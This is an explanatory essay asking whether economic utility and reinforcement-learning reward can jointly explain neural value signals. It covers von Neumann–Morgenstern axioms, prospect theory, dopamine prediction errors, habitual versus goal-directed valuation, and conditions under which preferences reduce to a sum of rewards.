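# Can economic utility and reinforcement-learning accounts of neural value signals be unified?

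## What do utility, reward and value mean in the two theories?

Economists assign numbers called utilities to outcomes so that a consistent chooser acts as if maximising them. Computer scientists who study reinforcement learning, which is how a machine or an animal can learn by trial and error, give a learner a number called reward at each step and ask how it can collect as much reward as possible over time. Neither theory began as an account of the brain, but in the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that midbrain nerve cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine fire much like one of the quantities in reinforcement learning. Others have since found cells in the frontal lobe whose firing follows how much an animal likes what is on offer. Neuroeconomists, who study these signals, use the word "value" for things from both theories. These may be one quantity under two names, or two quantities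 that happen to rise and fall together in most experiments. To tell which, one first has to know how each theory defines its quantity.

### Utility in economics

Modern economists mostly use "utility" in a thinner sense than the pleasure or usefulness the word suggests. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, traces this to a behaviourist tendency among economists, who have traditionally distrusted claims about people's attitudes unless they could restate them as claims about choices. Some, following Paul Samuelson's 1938 work, have wanted to define preference entirely in terms of choice. Under this approach, known as revealed preference, someone who chooses tea when coffee is also available prefers tea. Economists then need to check only that the person's choices are consistent, which means that the person should not choose coffee on another day when tea is available.

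Choices among guaranteed outcomes yield only a ranking. If a woman prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit, an economist can describe her preferences with the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or just as well with 100, 2 and 1. Such a utility is *ordinal*, so it doesn't measure how much more she likes apples. To get a *cardinal* utility, in which the sizes of the gaps are meaningful, economists need to watch her choose among gambles.

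The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how in the 1940s. They considered "lotteries", meaning any options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, and set four conditions (axioms) on a person's preferences among them:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
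- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A with C otherwise is at least as good as the same chance of B with C otherwise. Whatever two lotteries have in common should make no difference.

Their theorem is that a person meets these conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

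EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes of lottery L, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. Stefánsson adds a fifth axiom, which writers often forget. Under it, only the final probabilities matter, not whether one coin toss or three produced them.

Some of the axioms are easier to defend than others. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. Someone who will swap A for B and B for C, yet prefers A to C, will pay a little to get A back and can then repeat the cycle, losing money each time. Some people doubt continuity because they say they would accept no risk of death for £10, but the same people will take a small risk of death by crossing a road to pick up a £10 note. Completeness is harder to defend, since the theorem requires preferences over a vast number of lotteries that nobody will ever face.

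The axioms make the gaps between utilities measurable. Suppose the woman is indifferent between getting a banana for sure and a lottery with a 0.75 chance of an apple and a 0.25 chance of a citrus fruit. If we set the utility of the citrus fruit at 0 and the apple at 1, the banana has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so the theorem gives no meaning to "twice as much utility" or to comparisons of utility between people. A person who satisfies the axioms behaves *as if* computing expected utilities, but the brain need not contain any such numbers.

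Utility also need not rise in a straight line with money. If someone's utility is the square root of the amount in pounds, an even chance of £100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5 (half of 10), the same as £25 for sure. So £25 is this person's *certainty equivalent* for the gamble, the sure amount that is just as good, although the gamble pays £50 on average. Someone whose certainty equivalents are lower than the average payout is risk-averse. In expected utility theory, this is equivalent to having a concave utility curve, one that flattens as it rises, so that each further pound adds less utility than the one before (diminishing *marginal utility*). Someone whose curve steepens is risk-seeking.

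Curvature thus represents both how much extra money matters to someone and their attitude to risk, and critics have objected to this. Stefánsson imagines two people who both insist that each extra dollar matters equally to them, although one loves a gamble and the other detests it. The theory cannot describe them as they describe themselves. Also, if curvature is the only explanation for mild caution over small stakes, it implies absurd caution over large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that an expected-utility maximiser who at every level of wealth refuses an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum at all.

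People also violate the independence axiom in predictable ways. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky reported that 80 per cent of 95 respondents would take 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. But 65 per cent of the same 95 would take a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second pair of options has the same prizes as the first, with each chance of winning divided by four. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is more than 0.8 times u(4,000), and the second implies that it is less, so no utility function fits both. The choices were hypothetical, but Tversky and Kahneman note in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) that the major violations also appear with real payment.

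In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's replacement for expected utility theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of total wealth. The value curve is concave for gains, convex for losses and steeper for losses, and decision weights replace probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the curves by having 25 graduate students choose between gambles and lists of sure amounts. They inferred the sure amount each student considered equal to a gamble from these choices, rather than asking the student to guess it. The median student's value for a gain of x dollars was x to the power 0.88, almost a straight line, while losses counted 2.25 times as much. To accept an even chance of losing $50, the students wanted an even chance of winning $101. With the fitted weighting curve, a 5 per cent chance of a gain counts as about 13 per cent and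 an even chance as about 42 per cent. This weighting leads people to avoid risk in some gambles and seek it in others. The students considered a 71 per cent chance of $200, which pays $142 on average, only as good as a sure $100, but a 10 per cent chance of $50 was worth $9 to them, nearly double its average payout of $5.

According to Stefánsson, most economists still accept expected utility as the standard for how one *ought* to choose. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, made the inconsistent choices himself when he faced a problem of this type, then decided he had made a mistake and corrected them. But the brain produces the choices people actually make, so anyone looking for utility in neurons has to decide whether to look for a curve that obeys the axioms or one that fits behaviour.

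### Reward and learned value in reinforcement learning

Expected utility theory assumes a chooser who already knows what the outcomes are worth and how likely they are, whereas reinforcement learning describes a learner who has to find out. The oldest part of reinforcement learning comes from animal psychology. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell after it had been paired with food enough times, and this was at first attributed simply to the bell and food occurring close together in time. Leon Kamin then trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, added a second cue alongside it, and found that the rats learned almost nothing about the second cue. This effect, called blocking, suggests that animals learn from surprise, since the rats already expected the outcome when the second cue was added.

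Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner formalized this idea in 1972. *Value Learning through Reinforcement* (Daw and Tobler, 2014) presents their formula in two steps. On each trial, the animal predicts a reward V from the cue, receives a reward r and registers the prediction error, δ = r − V. It then updates its prediction to V + αδ, where the learning rate α is the fraction of the error it corrects. When several cues appear together, their predictions add up, which is why a first cue that fully predicts the reward leaves no error to change the prediction for the second.

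If a cue is always followed by a reward of 1, with α at 0.1 and V starting at 0, the error on the first trial is 1 and V rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9 and V rises to 0.19. On the third the error is 0.81, and after *n* trials V equals 1 − 0.9ⁿ. V passes 0.65 after 10 trials and reaches 0.99 after 44. V is a running average of past rewards, with exponentially less weight on older ones.

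The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as a single moment, so it makes the wrong prediction about second-order conditioning. If a click precedes a bell that already predicts food, dogs come to salivate at the click, even though no food ever follows on those trials. Under the rule, they should instead learn that the click signals no food, because the food that the bell predicts never comes.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto repaired this in the 1980s with *temporal-difference learning*. The learner moves through *states*, which are situations such as "bell now sounding" or "at the second junction of the maze", and in each it may take an *action*. Each step brings a reward, often zero. What the learner tries to predict is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

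V(t) = E[ r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … ]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies three steps off contributes 0.73. Waiting for the whole sum before learning anything would be slow and would strain the memory, but the equation has a useful property: everything after the first term is just γ times the value of the next state. If the learned values are right, then on average V(t) equals r(t) + γV(t+1). Any mismatch is an error that the learner can compute one step later:

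δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(t+1) − V(t)

This is the *reward prediction error*, and the learner corrects V(t) by αδ(t) as before. The shortcut relies on the assumption that the present state holds all the information relevant to what comes next.

The extra term γV(t+1) lets good news count before any reward arrives. When the click gives way to the bell, r is zero but the next state has a high value, so the error is positive and the click gains. The first example also changes. Suppose that the cue comes at unpredictable moments, that the learned value between trials stays at zero and, for simplicity, that γ is 1. The appearance of the cue now produces an error of its own:

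| Trial | Error at the cue | Error at the reward | Error if the reward fails to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 45 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

On rewarded trials, the errors at the cue and at the reward always add up to 1. With training, the positive error shifts from the reward to the cue, and a negative error appears whenever the reward doesn't follow the cue.

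The same error can guide action. A rat in a maze may reach a dead end many steps after the wrong turn, and then has to work out which turn was the mistake. Learned values make this manageable, because a step into a worse position gives a negative error at once. The rat can repeat actions that bring positive errors and drop those that bring negative ones.

### Brain regions and measurements

Most dopamine neurons sit in three adjoining cell groups in the midbrain, and the two discussed most often are the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. According to Daw and Tobler, a macaque has about 100,000 dopamine neurons, each with some 500,000 release sites. A single one reaches a large share of the 31 million neurons in the *striatum*, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. Fibres from the cortex end on the same striatal neurons, so dopamine released there could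 strengthen or weaken the links between a situation and an action. Neighbouring dopamine neurons are also electrically coupled and tend to fire alike, which, together with their wide reach, makes them well suited to broadcasting a single number. The third region that matters here is the *orbitofrontal cortex*, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. The firing of many neurons there varies with the subjective value of options, meaning their worth to one individual as measured by choices or bids.

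Researchers study these regions with instruments that measure different things. A fine electrode beside a single cell detects each impulse, so it can time changes in firing to within a fraction of a second, but only in the few cells it happens to meet. Voltammetry detects dopamine itself by its chemical signature, usually in the striatum of a rodent. It measures release at the target, which may not exactly follow the firing of the cell bodies. Functional MRI, the main method in people, tracks blood oxygen levels. Daw and Tobler caution that this is a nonspecific metabolic response, so a scan that matches prediction errors in the human striatum is weak evidence about dopamine in particular.

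### The finding of 1997

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys with the equations of temporal-difference learning. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, when the monkey had learned to reach as soon as the light appeared, the burst came at the light and the juice produced no response. If the monkey made a mistake and received no juice, firing dropped well below its resting rate when the juice would have come. No cue marked that moment, which was more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time.

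These are the three errors in the table: positive for an unexpected reward, positive for a cue that predicts one, and negative for an omitted reward. The responses occurred in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons. A piece of apple and a drop of juice produced similar bursts, while a puff of air to the hand produced none, which fits a signal that indicates whether an event is better or worse than expected, but not what the event is. Schultz and colleagues saw a drawback in this, because a learner with only this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

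They also ran the algorithm on a simulated version of the task, with cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. The error occurred at the reward at first and moved to the earlier cue with learning, as in the recordings. They gave the model a separate adjustable weight for each moment after a cue, but conceded that almost nothing was known about how a brain represents a stimulus over time. The match with the neurons therefore depends on an assumed representation of time as well as on the equations.

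Later experiments tested more than the shape of the response. Daw and Tobler describe an experiment by Christopher Fiorillo and colleagues in which five pictures signalled juice with probabilities from 0 to 1. As the juice became more likely, the burst at the picture grew and the burst at the juice shrank. Pascale Waelti and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment while recording from the neurons. Omitting juice after a blocked cue did not change the neurons' firing, as we would expect if the monkey was not expecting juice. Hannah Bayer and Paul Glimcher tested which rewards best explained the size of a burst. The current reward had a positive weight, and earlier rewards had negative weights that faded roughly exponentially. Subtracting a running average of past rewards from the current reward would produce the same pattern.

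That evidence is all correlational, but Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested causation by using light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment. The rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, across tasks, species and recording methods. They also list dopamine signals that the standard equations do not explain.

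### Where the reward number comes from

The equations above all contain r but do not determine what it is. Schultz and colleagues set it to 1 in the simulation. In an engineered system, the designer's goals fix the reward, but a monkey has no designer. Schultz and colleagues define a monkey's reward as the positive value the animal ascribes to an object, an act or an internal state, and say this value changes with its condition and experience. Their definition is therefore subjective, while the r in their model is a constant they chose.

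In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015) points out that the eye has receptors for light but no organ has receptors for reward, so physics and chemistry can describe a drop of juice without revealing how rewarding it is. Only behaviour reveals that, because a reward is whatever makes an individual come back for more. This is close to how economists arrive at utility. If a researcher sets r, the reward term in the reinforcement-learning model, equal to the volume of juice, doubling an unexpected drop doubles the predicted error, even for a monkey that cares much less about the second half than the first. If the researcher instead infers r from the monkey's choices, reward begins to look like utility by construction, and the agreement of the two theories is no longer a discovery. A test needs a utility curve estimated from choices alone, separate recordings of neurons, and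 rewards of several sizes. The lever task used only one size of drop, so it could not distinguish between volume, subjective value and utility. An experimenter can scale any of them to 1, and all three then predict the same burst.

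## How does the standard framework divide a decision into stages?

Utility and learned value may belong to different parts of a decision, so it helps to separate the parts before looking for either in the brain. Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, proposed what became the standard division. They were partly trying to clear up the field's loose use of "reward" and "value". They split a decision into five processes:

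1. **Representation.** The animal works out its internal state (such as hunger), its external state (such as a threat nearby) and which actions are open to it.
2. **Valuation.** It gives each of those actions a value.
3. **Action selection.** It compares the values and picks an action.
4. **Outcome evaluation.** Once it has acted, it measures how desirable the result is.
5. **Learning.** It uses that measurement to update the other processes.

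Rangel and colleagues did not mean this as a rigid sequence. Nobody knew in 2008, for example, whether the brain finishes valuing the options before it starts selecting among them. But the division does predict that the brain needs one value signal at the time of the decision and a separate one at the time of the outcome. A diner who orders a curry estimates how good it will be, and after the first mouthful can measure how good it is. Learning depends on the difference between the two values, so one signal cannot represent both. In economics, the two signals could correspond to the expected utility of a gamble and the utility of the prize it pays out. In reinforcement learning, they could correspond to learned value and reward.

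Brain scans offer some support for an outcome signal. Activity in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex rises with how much people say they are enjoying a smell, a taste or a piece of music, and the response to a food falls once they have eaten their fill of it. In one experiment that Rangel and colleagues review, the response to an odour also depended on whether people thought they were smelling cheddar cheese or a sweaty sock. However, activity in the same region also follows the value of options at the moment of choice, so location alone does not separate the two signals.

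Timing does not always separate value signals from prediction errors either. In *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice*, Rangel and Clithero (2014) point out that seeing better-than-average options is good news, so it produces a positive prediction error just when the brain should be computing the options' values. In some experimental designs the two quantities are perfectly correlated, so a reported "value signal" could be either.

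### Three kinds of valuation

Rangel and colleagues also divide valuation itself into three systems, mainly because of how animals and people behave.

| Valuation | Actions it covers | Source of the value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlovian | A few responses that evolution has prepared, such as approaching food | Often inborn, though learning can attach the response to new cues | Eating everything on the plate |
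| Habitual | Many actions, after practice | A stored estimate built up from past reward | A morning cup of coffee |
| Goal-directed | Actions whose outcomes the animal can predict | The likely outcome and what it is worth now | Choosing a film |

The three kinds of valuation often agree, as when a hungry person sits down to a meal, but they can also conflict. If an experimenter rewards an animal for running away from food, its Pavlovian valuation still favours running towards the food. An alcoholic at a bar may have a strong habit of drinking and also know that a drink would be a bad idea.

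Habitual and goal-directed valuation are hard to tell apart because a rat that presses a lever for food looks the same under either. Habitual valuation corresponds to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's theory that reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, while goal-directed valuation corresponds to Edward Tolman's theory that animals learn which outcome an action brings. As Drummond and Niv explain, Tolman's theory implies that a rat should press less if it stops wanting the food, or if pressing stops producing it.

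Psychologists test this by changing what the food is worth. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe a typical experiment. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, the compartment where a pellet arrives. The experimenters then *devalue* the pellets, by letting the rats fill up on them or by pairing them with illness, and return the rats to the lever. No pellets arrive during this test, so the rats cannot learn from experience that pressing now brings food they don't want. A rat that works out the outcome of pressing should slow down at once, while one that relies on a stored value should carry on, because nothing has yet changed that value.

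After moderate training, devaluation sharply reduces rats' lever pressing, but after extensive training it makes little difference. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum (its upper, outer part) still respond to devaluation after extensive training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, fail to respond even after moderate training. These opposite effects are strong evidence for two mechanisms that can each work without the other. Mere inattention in overtrained rats would not easily explain why damage to one area restores their sensitivity to devaluation and damage to another abolishes it in rats with less training.

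### Where utility and Q-learning fit

The goal-directed value of an action *a* is an average over the outcomes it might bring:

Value(a) = P(o₁|a)·u(o₁) + P(o₂|a)·u(o₂) + …

P(o₁|a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome o₁, and u(o₁) is that outcome's value to the animal in its current state. This is the expected utility formula with an action in place of a lottery. Prospect theory changes the weights and the value curve but keeps the same form, so Rangel and colleagues place both theories under goal-directed valuation. They note that much less was known about how risk affects habitual values.

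For habits they use *Q-learning*, a form of temporal-difference learning that stores a value, Q, for each action in each state. Its prediction error has the same form as before, with the values of actions in place of the values of states:

δ = r + γ·max Q(next state, next action) − Q(state, action)

"Max" picks out the best action available in the next state. As before, the learner adds a fraction of δ to the stored value, which was too low if the error is positive and too high if it is negative. (Rangel and colleagues' box on the algorithm has these two cases the wrong way round, though its update rule is correct.)

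A Q-learner can learn the value of an action without representing where the action leads or what kind of reward it brings. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) describe such a "cached" value as an idea of how good a reward is, without any knowledge of what it was. Devaluing the reward therefore reveals whether a choice relies on a cached value. If a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat and 0.1 to a full one, the goal-directed value of a press that always yields a pellet drops to 0.1 as soon as the rat is full, while the cached value stays at 1 until the rat presses again and registers an error.

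Before the rat was full, though, both methods gave a value of 1. In a stable environment, and under some technical conditions, Q-learning eventually learns the correct average values, which goal-directed valuation is also meant to compute. A neural signal that matches choices in a stable, well-practised task could therefore come from either method. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what an outcome is worth or which action produces it.

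### How control might pass between systems

The two methods usually agree in the end, but Daw, Niv and Dayan argue that an animal needs both because each is more accurate in different circumstances. They describe goal-directed valuation as a *tree search*, because the animal works through a branching set of possible futures. A search makes good use of scarce experience, since one new fact about the food can change the value of every action that leads to it. But long searches take time and memory, and errors build up at each step. Looking up a cached value is easy, but the value may be out of date, because a new reward changes the values of earlier actions only gradually.

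Under this proposal, each method produces a probability distribution over the true value of an action. The variance of that distribution measures the method's uncertainty, and the animal acts on the value from the more certain method, even if that value is lower. This uncertainty differs from risk. If a rat knows that a lever gives a reward exactly half the time, the lever is risky, but the rat is certain of its value.

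In their simulations, tree search was more certain early in training, and the cache later took over for lever pressing. The cache did not take over for entering the magazine, which is one step closer to the food and needs a shorter search. It also did not take over when two actions led to two different foods, because the same amount of experience then had to cover more possibilities. Real rats show both exceptions, although the magazine result was statistically significant only after the experimenters pooled several groups. The match is less impressive because Daw, Niv and Dayan aimed to reproduce the pattern and not the exact response rates, and because they assumed that errors accumulate in tree search.

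In this model, the planning and habit systems serve the same ends, and habit may be the better guide when planning is difficult and the animal has had plenty of practice. Some economists have instead described self-control as a conflict between a rational system and an impulsive one.

### A task for people

Devaluation gives an experimenter one clear comparison. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) devised what is now called the two-step task to follow both kinds of valuation from trial to trial. Their paper, *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, uses the computational terms *model-free* for habitual valuation and *model-based* for goal-directed valuation.

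Seventeen people did 201 trials each in an MRI scanner. On each trial they first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the other did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted between 25 and 75 per cent, so people had to keep learning.

The most informative trials are wins after an unusual transition. Suppose someone picks the symbol that usually leads to pink, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner strengthens whatever choice came before a reward, so it should pick the same symbol again. A planner should switch, because the other symbol leads to blue more often. If the win raises the planner's estimate of the blue screen's value by 0.2, the value of the other symbol rises by 0.14 and that of the chosen symbol by only 0.06.

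The group showed both tendencies. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model in which each person's first choice depended on a mixture:

Q = w·Q(model-based) + (1 − w)·Q(model-free)

The median *w* was 0.39, so model-free values had a weight of 61 per cent, though people varied a good deal.

Daw and colleagues found that they could explain scans of activity in the ventral striatum (the lower part of the striatum) better by adding model-based predictions. This was more surprising, because on the usual account the region should reflect only model-free prediction errors. The signal was also more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. That correlation explained 28 per cent of the variation among only 17 people, so its true size is uncertain. A separate analysis of activity at the start of each trial found no significant model-based effect across the group, although the effect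 was again larger in people who planned more.

It is also unclear whether dopamine carries the mixture, since the scans do not measure dopamine. Daw and colleagues accept that the model-based part may come from other sources, such as cortical inputs. In theory, a planner has to learn which states follow which actions and what rewards they bring, but it does not need an error in long-run value to do so. Daw and colleagues suggest that such an error might instead train habits, by letting the learner store the conclusions of earlier planning for later use.

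Two later experiments tried to shift the balance directly. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) disrupted part of the right prefrontal cortex, and people's choices became more model-free. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. In *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012) found that raising people's dopamine levels made their choices more model-based. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that dopamine serves only habits, but a general rise in dopamine is very different from the brief bursts that resemble prediction errors.

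### Is economic value ever stored?

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa studies economic choice in monkeys, and Geoffrey Schoenbaum studies how animals learn associations. Both fields often examine the orbitofrontal cortex, but they had developed largely separately. In *Dialogue on economic choice, learning theory, and neuronal representations*, Padoa-Schioppa and Schoenbaum (2015) compared the fields' vocabularies and found that what learning theorists call an outcome may correspond to what neuroeconomists call a good. They agreed that the value of a good is subjective, changes with devaluation and is computed on the fly rather than cached. They left many other differences unresolved.

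Learning theorists had not always read the economic work this way. *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues* describes how its authors first took the value signals in the monkey studies to be cached ones, independent of what the outcome was. One of the researchers behind those studies later stated that economic value depends closely on the identity of the outcome, and that devaluation changes it. The paper also raises the possibility that extended training could alter what the neurons represent. The monkeys in those studies had a lot of training, and extensive training is what makes a rat's lever pressing insensitive to devaluation. (Whether these neurons encode value at all is a separate dispute.)

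The agreement is partly about definitions. If "economic value" means a value computed at the time of choice, an overtrained rat that keeps pressing for unwanted pellets is not acting on economic value. But an economist who infers utility from choices doesn't normally ask which kind of valuation produced them, and the rat's choices may be consistent. Economists could count only goal-directed choices, which would give their utilities a clear place in the framework but leave out much of what animals and people do. If they count every choice, the utility they infer may blend two computations, much like the mixture in the two-step task.

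### What later work changed

The question that researchers have answered most fully since 2008 is how the brain might compare values. At the time, the only available models came from research on perception, and Rangel and colleagues did not know if they would apply to choices based on value. By 2014, Rangel and Clithero could report that one of them, the *drift-diffusion model*, describes both choices and reaction times very accurately. For a choice between accepting and refusing an offer, a running total R starts at zero and changes at each moment:

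R(t+1) = R(t) + θ·[value of yes − value of no] + noise

The constant θ sets how fast R drifts. The person accepts if R reaches an upper barrier and refuses if it reaches a lower one. When the values are close, R drifts slowly, so the person takes longer to choose and makes more mistakes. In this model, valuation continues until the comparison ends, which suggests that the two processes overlap.

Rangel and Clithero also divide valuation more finely. For a hungry rat that has to make ten painful nose pokes to get food, they distinguish the value of eating the food, the negative value of the pokes and the net value of acting. A model that computes the net value first and one that feeds the two separate values straight into the comparison can predict identical behaviour, so only neural evidence could tell them apart.

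There has also been progress on representation, where Rangel and colleagues had asked how the brain decides which actions to consider. Across nine experiments with 3,972 US residents, Morris and colleagues found that cached values bring to mind a few actions that worked well in the past, even when that success is irrelevant to the present problem. People then plan within this small set. In this account, cached values and planning work in sequence, whereas in Daw, Niv and Dayan's model they compete.

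Researchers know less about how control passes between systems. Rangel (2009), in *The Neuroeconomics of Simple Goal-Directed Choice*, wrote that next to nothing was known about it. Uncertainty remains one candidate explanation, and Kool and colleagues (2018) also emphasise that planning always takes more time and computation than looking up a stored value.

The two-step task is also harder to interpret than it first appeared. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) warns that changing the task's structure changes what each strategy predicts, so a pattern that indicates planning in one version may not do so in another. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) considers whether choices that seem model-free might come from people selecting whole sequences of actions. The task is still in use, and *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following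 Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) gives model-based and model-free values separate weights to avoid assuming that someone who plans more must rely less on habit.

The three-system division has held up better as a description of computations than of brain anatomy. Devaluation experiments still distinguish two ways of valuing an action, and damage to different brain areas can remove either one. But Rangel and colleagues warned that the systems probably share parts, and the mixed signals in the striatum are consistent with this. The separation between Pavlovian valuation and the other two systems is also uncertain. *Action versus valence in decision making* reviews evidence that Pavlovian responses depend on different circuits from learned actions, but reports experiments that found no such separation.

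## Is reward in reinforcement learning the same thing as utility?

Expected utility and learned value are both averages of a quantity over possible outcomes. In reinforcement learning that quantity is reward, and because the theory does not specify how large a reward must be, a modeller can set it equal to utility. The two theories then agree for a single choice, but for rewards spread over time they agree only if preferences meet conditions beyond the four axioms of expected utility theory.

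### A single choice

Suppose a monkey can choose between 4.5 drops of juice for sure and a gamble that pays 1 or 9 drops with equal probability. Daw and Tobler show that if a learner corrects its prediction errors, its estimate eventually fluctuates around the average reward. If the reward is the number of drops, the learned value of the gamble is about 5, so the learner prefers it to the sure 4.5. If the reward is the square root of the number of drops, the gamble gives a reward of 1 or 3, and its learned value is about 2. The sure option is then worth 2.12, so the learner rejects the gamble.

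The 2 is the gamble's expected utility for a chooser with square-root utility, and the certainty equivalent is 4 drops, because the square root of 4 is 2. The second learner uses the same learning rule as the first, so its risk aversion comes entirely from the reward.

The agreement is only approximate while the learning rate stays fixed. At a rate of 0.1, the second learner's estimate typically differs from 2 by about 0.23, twice the gap between the two options. If the learner keeps sampling both, it will often rank them wrongly. It needs a learning rate that shrinks with experience to settle on the exact expected utility.

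A learner of this kind also behaves more like the ideal chooser in economic theory than like real people. It weights each outcome by its frequency, so once its values have settled, it obeys the independence axiom whatever rewards it receives. Unlike many of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, it would not reverse its preference between two options when the chance of winning each was divided by four.

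### Rewards over time

Adding the utilities of separate payments can rank plans differently from taking the utility of their total. Suppose someone with square-root utility can choose between two payments of 4 and a payment of 9 followed by nothing. If each payment has its own utility, the first plan is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and the second 3 + 0 = 3, so the person prefers the equal payments. If utility applies to the total, the first plan is worth √8 ≈ 2.83 and the second √9 = 3, so the person prefers the unequal payments.

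It can be reasonable to value each payment separately or to value only the total. A thirsty monkey swallows each drop of juice as it comes, so valuing each drop separately makes sense. A person can save money and spend it later, so only the total may matter. But a reinforcement learner adds up its rewards, so if its reward is the utility of each payment, it will always choose the equal payments.

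Rewarding the agent with the *increase* in the utility of everything received so far can make it maximize the utility of the total. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that this method works for any utility function over whole histories. In the example, the first payment of 4 earns a reward of 2 and the second earns 0.83, which add up to the required 2.83. But two identical payments now bring different rewards, depending on what came before, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

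The usual remedy is to include the relevant part of the past in the learner's description of its present state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) does this with a "stock", a quantity updated throughout each episode. If utility is the square root of total reward, the stock only has to be the total so far, because the order of the rewards doesn't matter. Other preferences may require remembering more of the past. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the smallest memory that is sufficient. Roughly, two histories can be stored as the same memory if they lead to the same situation and every future plan is worth the same after either one.

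Attitudes to risk can create the same need for memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a learner first receives 0 or 1 at random and can then choose to receive 0 or 1. It prefers its total to have a high average and low variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. The second strategy is better if the learner would give up more than 2 units of average total to avoid each unit of variance, but it requires the learner to remember the first reward.

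### Which preferences fit a sum of rewards?

Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that one can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In economic terms, this is a claim about preferences over whole histories, the complete sequences of what happened and what the learner did. If one treats these histories as the outcomes of lotteries, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms already give each history a utility. But the axioms do not determine how the utility of a long history relates to the utilities of its parts, so it need not be a sum of rewards.

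*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds a condition called *memorylessness*: if two possible futures follow the same past, that past should not affect which of them is better. The utility of a history then equals a reward for the first step, *r*, plus a multiplier, *m*, times the utility of everything afterwards. This follows because attaching the same first step to every future leaves the ranking of all gambles on those futures unchanged, and two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. The shift in the zero is *r*, and the change of unit is *m*.

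The multiplier plays the role of the discount factor, but memorylessness allows it to be any positive number and to differ from step to step. Stronger conditions restrict it further:

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a first step followed by history *h* |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Memorylessness | r + m·u(h), where m is positive and can vary with the step |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r + γ·u(h), where γ is between 0 and 1 and can vary with the step |
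| Temporal γ-indifference with the same γ at every step | r + γ·u(h), the usual discounted sum |
| Additivity | r + u(h), a plain sum |

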